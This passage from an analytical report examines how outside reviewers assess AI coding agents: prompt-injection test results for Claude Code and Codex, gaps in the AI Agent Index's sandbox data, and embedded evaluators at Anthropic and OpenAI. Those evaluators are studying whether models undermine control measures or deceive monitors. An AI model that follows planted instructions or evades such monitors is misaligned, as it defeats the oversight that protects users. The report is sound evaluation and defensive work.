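Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases during a two-week pilot. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

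Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with Codex. The testers used 72 scenarios with planted instructions and ran each ten times:

| Agent and model | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permissions bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
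| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The perfect score is weak evidence of how well Claude Code's classifier works, because the models themselves resisted almost all the attacks without it. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 different scenarios. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar attacks.

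The Codex rows are more informative about its reviewer, Auto-review. Switching from full access to Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%, well short of the 99.3% of synthetic attacks that it caught in OpenAI's own test. The two results can both be right because Auto-review judges only actions that need approval, and many of these attacks went through a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results came out.

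Error rates like these can go out of date even if the harness stays the same. In April, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at judging both risk and the user's intentions. A published error rate therefore needs the model's name, the test date, and the commit.

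## How reviewers report and reduce what they cannot see

No outside reviewer sees all of an agent, so readers of any finding about its limits need to know which parts stayed hidden and whether those parts could change the finding. Most reviewers only note what they could not see, but since the autumn of 2026 a few have been working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the AI Agent Index counts as evidence

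*The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, published in February 2026, is a public survey of what developers disclose about their agents. It covers 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, five agents that work mainly through a browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Each took particular fields across all the agents, which made the judgments more consistent, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 entries, under 3%, and settled them by discussion. That rate measures how well people agree about the same documents, not how well the documents describe the software.

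The researchers used documentation, websites, demos, papers, company policies and letters from developers as evidence, and ran no experiments. Seven of the 30 agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI, have an open-source harness, but even for these the annotators used documentation and readme files instead of the code.

Developers had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied at all, and only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments. The correspondence is confidential, so readers can't tell which entries changed because a company objected.

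An earlier edition covered 67 agents, many from academic groups, which replied more often. The two editions used different selection rules, and only nine fields stayed the same, so comparing them would provide little evidence about whether developers have become more open.

### Nine documented sandboxes and 17 blanks

The sandboxing field records where an agent runs, such as in a virtual machine or on the user's computer, and how that environment is set up. For hosted products, the annotators wanted specific details about how the agent is contained, so a general description of the company's cloud servers wasn't enough.

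Staufer and colleagues use three codes for entries without a description. "None found" means they found no public information, "None" means they confirmed the feature is absent, and "Not applicable" means the field doesn't fit the agent.

They found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for nine of the 30 agents, mostly command-line tools and browser agents. Another 17 have "None found". The remaining four presumably have entries that describe some other safeguard or confirm that there is no sandbox. (The paper's chart of missing safety information adds up to 133 entries, while its text gives 135, so the 17 could be off by one or two.)

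Suppose the nine documents are accurate and the remaining four agents have no sandbox. Depending on the 17 blanks, anywhere from 9 to 26 of the 30 agents (30% to 87%) could then have one. Anyone who reports that "only 30% of agents have a sandbox" is assuming, without saying so, that every blank means no sandbox.

That assumption is probably wrong, because a company can run each customer's task in its own virtual machine without publishing the fact. The annotators also covered only documents in English and Mandarin. Business platforms lack information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat applications, and Staufer and colleagues observe that developers of business platforms treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security. A comparison of sandboxes across the two groups would therefore partly measure what developers choose to write about.

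The codes also give developers a reason not to disclose that an agent lacks a sandbox. Pi's developer states that the agent has none, so Pi would get "None" if it were in the Index. A developer that said nothing about a missing sandbox would get "None found", which looks better.

Some indexes don't distinguish between something undisclosed and something absent. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a university centre that scores companies on disclosure, gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired the training data for two of its models, although OpenAI had named some broad sources, such as public information and material from partners. That is a reasonable score for disclosure. But if a reviewer scored sandboxes this way, a secret sandbox and a missing one would both get 0, and readers would probably take the score as a judgment of the agent itself.

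Documentation of a sandbox also doesn't show that the agent uses it. Staufer and colleagues describe the Index as "verified information", but they checked only that their sources support each entry. If a project's documentation had advertised a sandbox module that the agent never calls, like the one in Codewhale's repository, their method would have counted it.

### Do the entries agree with the code?

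Codex and Gemini CLI are the only open-source agents in both the Index and the two comparative source-code studies. Claude Code is a useful third case because Barbaste and colleagues read its leaked source, and Staufer and colleagues print its full entry as a sample.

The Index and the code readings agree about which of the three harnesses are open, but they agree less about approvals. According to Staufer and colleagues, three developer tools, presumably Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, require explicit confirmation for sensitive operations like file edits and commands. This is too broad for Codex, because its workspace-write mode requires approval only for actions that go beyond the sandbox. Someone relying on the summary could think that a person sees every command.

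For Gemini CLI, documentation has an advantage over code. Rombaut's table omits the tool's optional sandbox, but an annotator who starts with Google's page on the sandbox is unlikely to leave it out.

The Claude Code entry ought to be the Index's best, since this was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. It correctly describes a sandbox for shell commands that restricts files and the network and that the user turns on with `/sandbox`. This matches Barbaste and colleagues, who list the sandbox as optional. Other parts of the entry are weaker:

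- It states that Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. With the sandbox off, a shell command that the user approves can write wherever the user can.
- It describes the agent as read-only until the user approves an edit or command. That no longer holds for sessions that start in auto mode.
- It lists blocked websites and confirmation of purchases among the safeguards, but cites a help page about Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

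Only the second of these errors is due to age. In these three cases, the Index is a good guide to which features exist but a poor guide to what they cover or when they apply. Anyone can look up the sources and send corrections on the AI Agent Index website, so such errors are at least easy to trace.

### Other ways to handle a hidden part

Rombaut left Claude Code out of the study. This is honest, takes little effort, and keeps every remaining claim checkable, but it means the study doesn't cover one of the most widely used agents. Staufer and colleagues similarly excluded agents that companies use only internally, which they acknowledge are much more opaque than the ones they covered.

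Other reviewers keep the agent in their review and label its source availability. Agent Safehouse puts "Source Availability: Open source" at the top of its Codex analysis. The label is correct for the repository, but a reader could take it to cover the whole product, including the hosted model and the requirements that Codex downloads from a server. Separate labels for each part would be more informative.

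METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tags each past assessment on its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* as "Partnership" or "No company involvement". For example, its work on GPT-5 was a partnership, while its work on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement. Readers can tell from the tag whether the company helped, but not how much METR saw as a result.

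Reviewers can pin findings to a version of a document as well as a version of code. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences. The updated review covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR promised a further review if the final changes materially affected its opinion. A reviewer has to repeat this careful work for as long as the developer keeps editing, and few people who read an agent's code will do that for every release.

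Marking a finding as uncertain takes less work, but the mark is easy to lose. While working, the Index's annotators used "Not available" when they were confident that no information existed and "UNSURE" when it might exist somewhere. The three codes in the finished Index don't keep this distinction, so a reader can't tell how many of the 17 blanks the annotators were confident about.

Reviewers can also ask the developer and report the answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sent companies a questionnaire. OpenAI answered that outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, had tested early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. It added that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant". A survey like this can reveal unpublished facts, but the developer chooses the wording and decides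 what is relevant, and readers have no way to check the answers. The low response to the Index also shows that most companies may not answer.

The remaining option is to ask for access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover all the places where it uses a model. Nobody can learn that by testing the finished model or reading a public repository.

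### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An outside evaluator can instead examine the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

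The six-person METR team has access to Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as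 fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR accepted no payment beyond free use of the models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the argument. When an assessor has inside access, readers have to trust the assessor instead of the developer. This is an improvement if the assessor is independent and competent, but readers still can't check the evidence themselves. The reading of Codex's macOS profile is much narrower, but readers can check it against the same file.

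METR tells readers how much the redactions matter. A note at the top of its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This is far more useful than just stating that some information is confidential. METR also seems able to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

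### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, and whether anyone would notice. The work covers training, evaluations and the company's internal use of its models.

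Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

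Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a record of what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Other reviewers could publish a similar record with almost no extra work.

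| Assessor and company | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine controls, and whether this is detectable | Redactions; employees' statements need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; a preliminary plan to test monitors | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
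| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Will publish findings, but mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors also included a period to fix findings before publication. This is ordinary good practice for a security flaw, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a published claim is false, because users keep relying on the claim in the meantime.

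Critics think the programme is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

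### Has anyone inside checked the sandboxes?

Neither company has announced an assessment of the sandbox or server-side settings in its coding agent. The subjects in the table mostly concern how models behave and whether tests or monitors detect it. A monitor raises an alarm when it detects bad behaviour, whereas a sandbox blocks an action whether or not anyone has noticed it. Even a very good report on OpenAI's monitors would not show whether Codex's cloud containers remove a user's passwords on time.

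Some reviewers' access could be enough for such a check. OpenAI lists source code and monitoring systems among the resources that assessors may receive when an assessment needs them. METR has broader access at Anthropic, and Anthropic's public description doesn't rule out access to product settings. But access to evidence is not itself a finding, and METR's published work from Anthropic is about the pace of research.

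The missing check would be fairly small. An assessor at Anthropic could find out when Claude Code's closed core calls the open sandbox runtime, and with which settings. An assessor at OpenAI could find out how often Codex starts without an organisation's requirements because they failed to download. Both questions have definite answers that the companies could probably release without revealing trade secrets. They are also much easier to answer than whether a model is deceptive, so it is a little surprising that nobody has put them on the list.

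### A model finding

Outsiders could make a more immediate improvement by writing each finding so that its gaps are visible. A useful finding states the claim, the exact code, the configuration, the platform, the method, the unseen parts and the condition under which the finding expires. It could also state whether each unseen part could change the verdict, as METR's treatment of redactions suggests.

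Here is how this looks for one claim about Codex CLI, using Agent Safehouse's reading:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A shell command that the model proposes, and any process it starts, cannot open a network connection |
| Verdict | Confirmed for the route traced in the code |
| Commit | `26d9bddc52f88d9c88f5dd3740b65f675b7eac42`, read on 12 February 2026 |
| Configuration | Workspace-write mode, network access off, no proxy, no approved exception |
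| Platform | macOS, with Apple's `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec` |
| Method | Source reading of the functions that choose the sandbox, wrap the command and start it, and of the macOS profile; no test on a running copy |
| Unseen parts that could change the verdict | The shipped program, Apple's enforcement code, and server-side or local settings that alter the configuration |
| Unseen part that could not | The hosted model, because the profile applies to every command on this route |
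| Not covered | Other routes by which Codex starts a process, MCP servers, and Codex's own connections |
| Expires when | A later commit changes those functions or the profile, or Apple changes how `sandbox-exec` works |

The entry is much longer than "Codex has no network access", but a reader can tell what would refute it. It also prevents the most likely misuse, quoting the verdict for Windows or for a session in full-access mode.

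An expiry condition is better than a fixed date because code can change the next day or stay the same for a year. Anyone can compare the relevant files at two commits, and if they haven't changed, the February reading still holds for this route. If they have changed, the finding may still be true, but somebody has to read the new code before applying the finding to the current release. Given how quickly Codex changes, this finding has very probably expired.

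The same form would be hard to fill in for Codex's cloud service, because a reviewer would have no public commit to enter and the finding could go out of date without outsiders being able to tell. An embedded assessor could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the settings they examined, as Kroll and colleagues propose for government decisions. A later assessor could then check whether the settings had changed.
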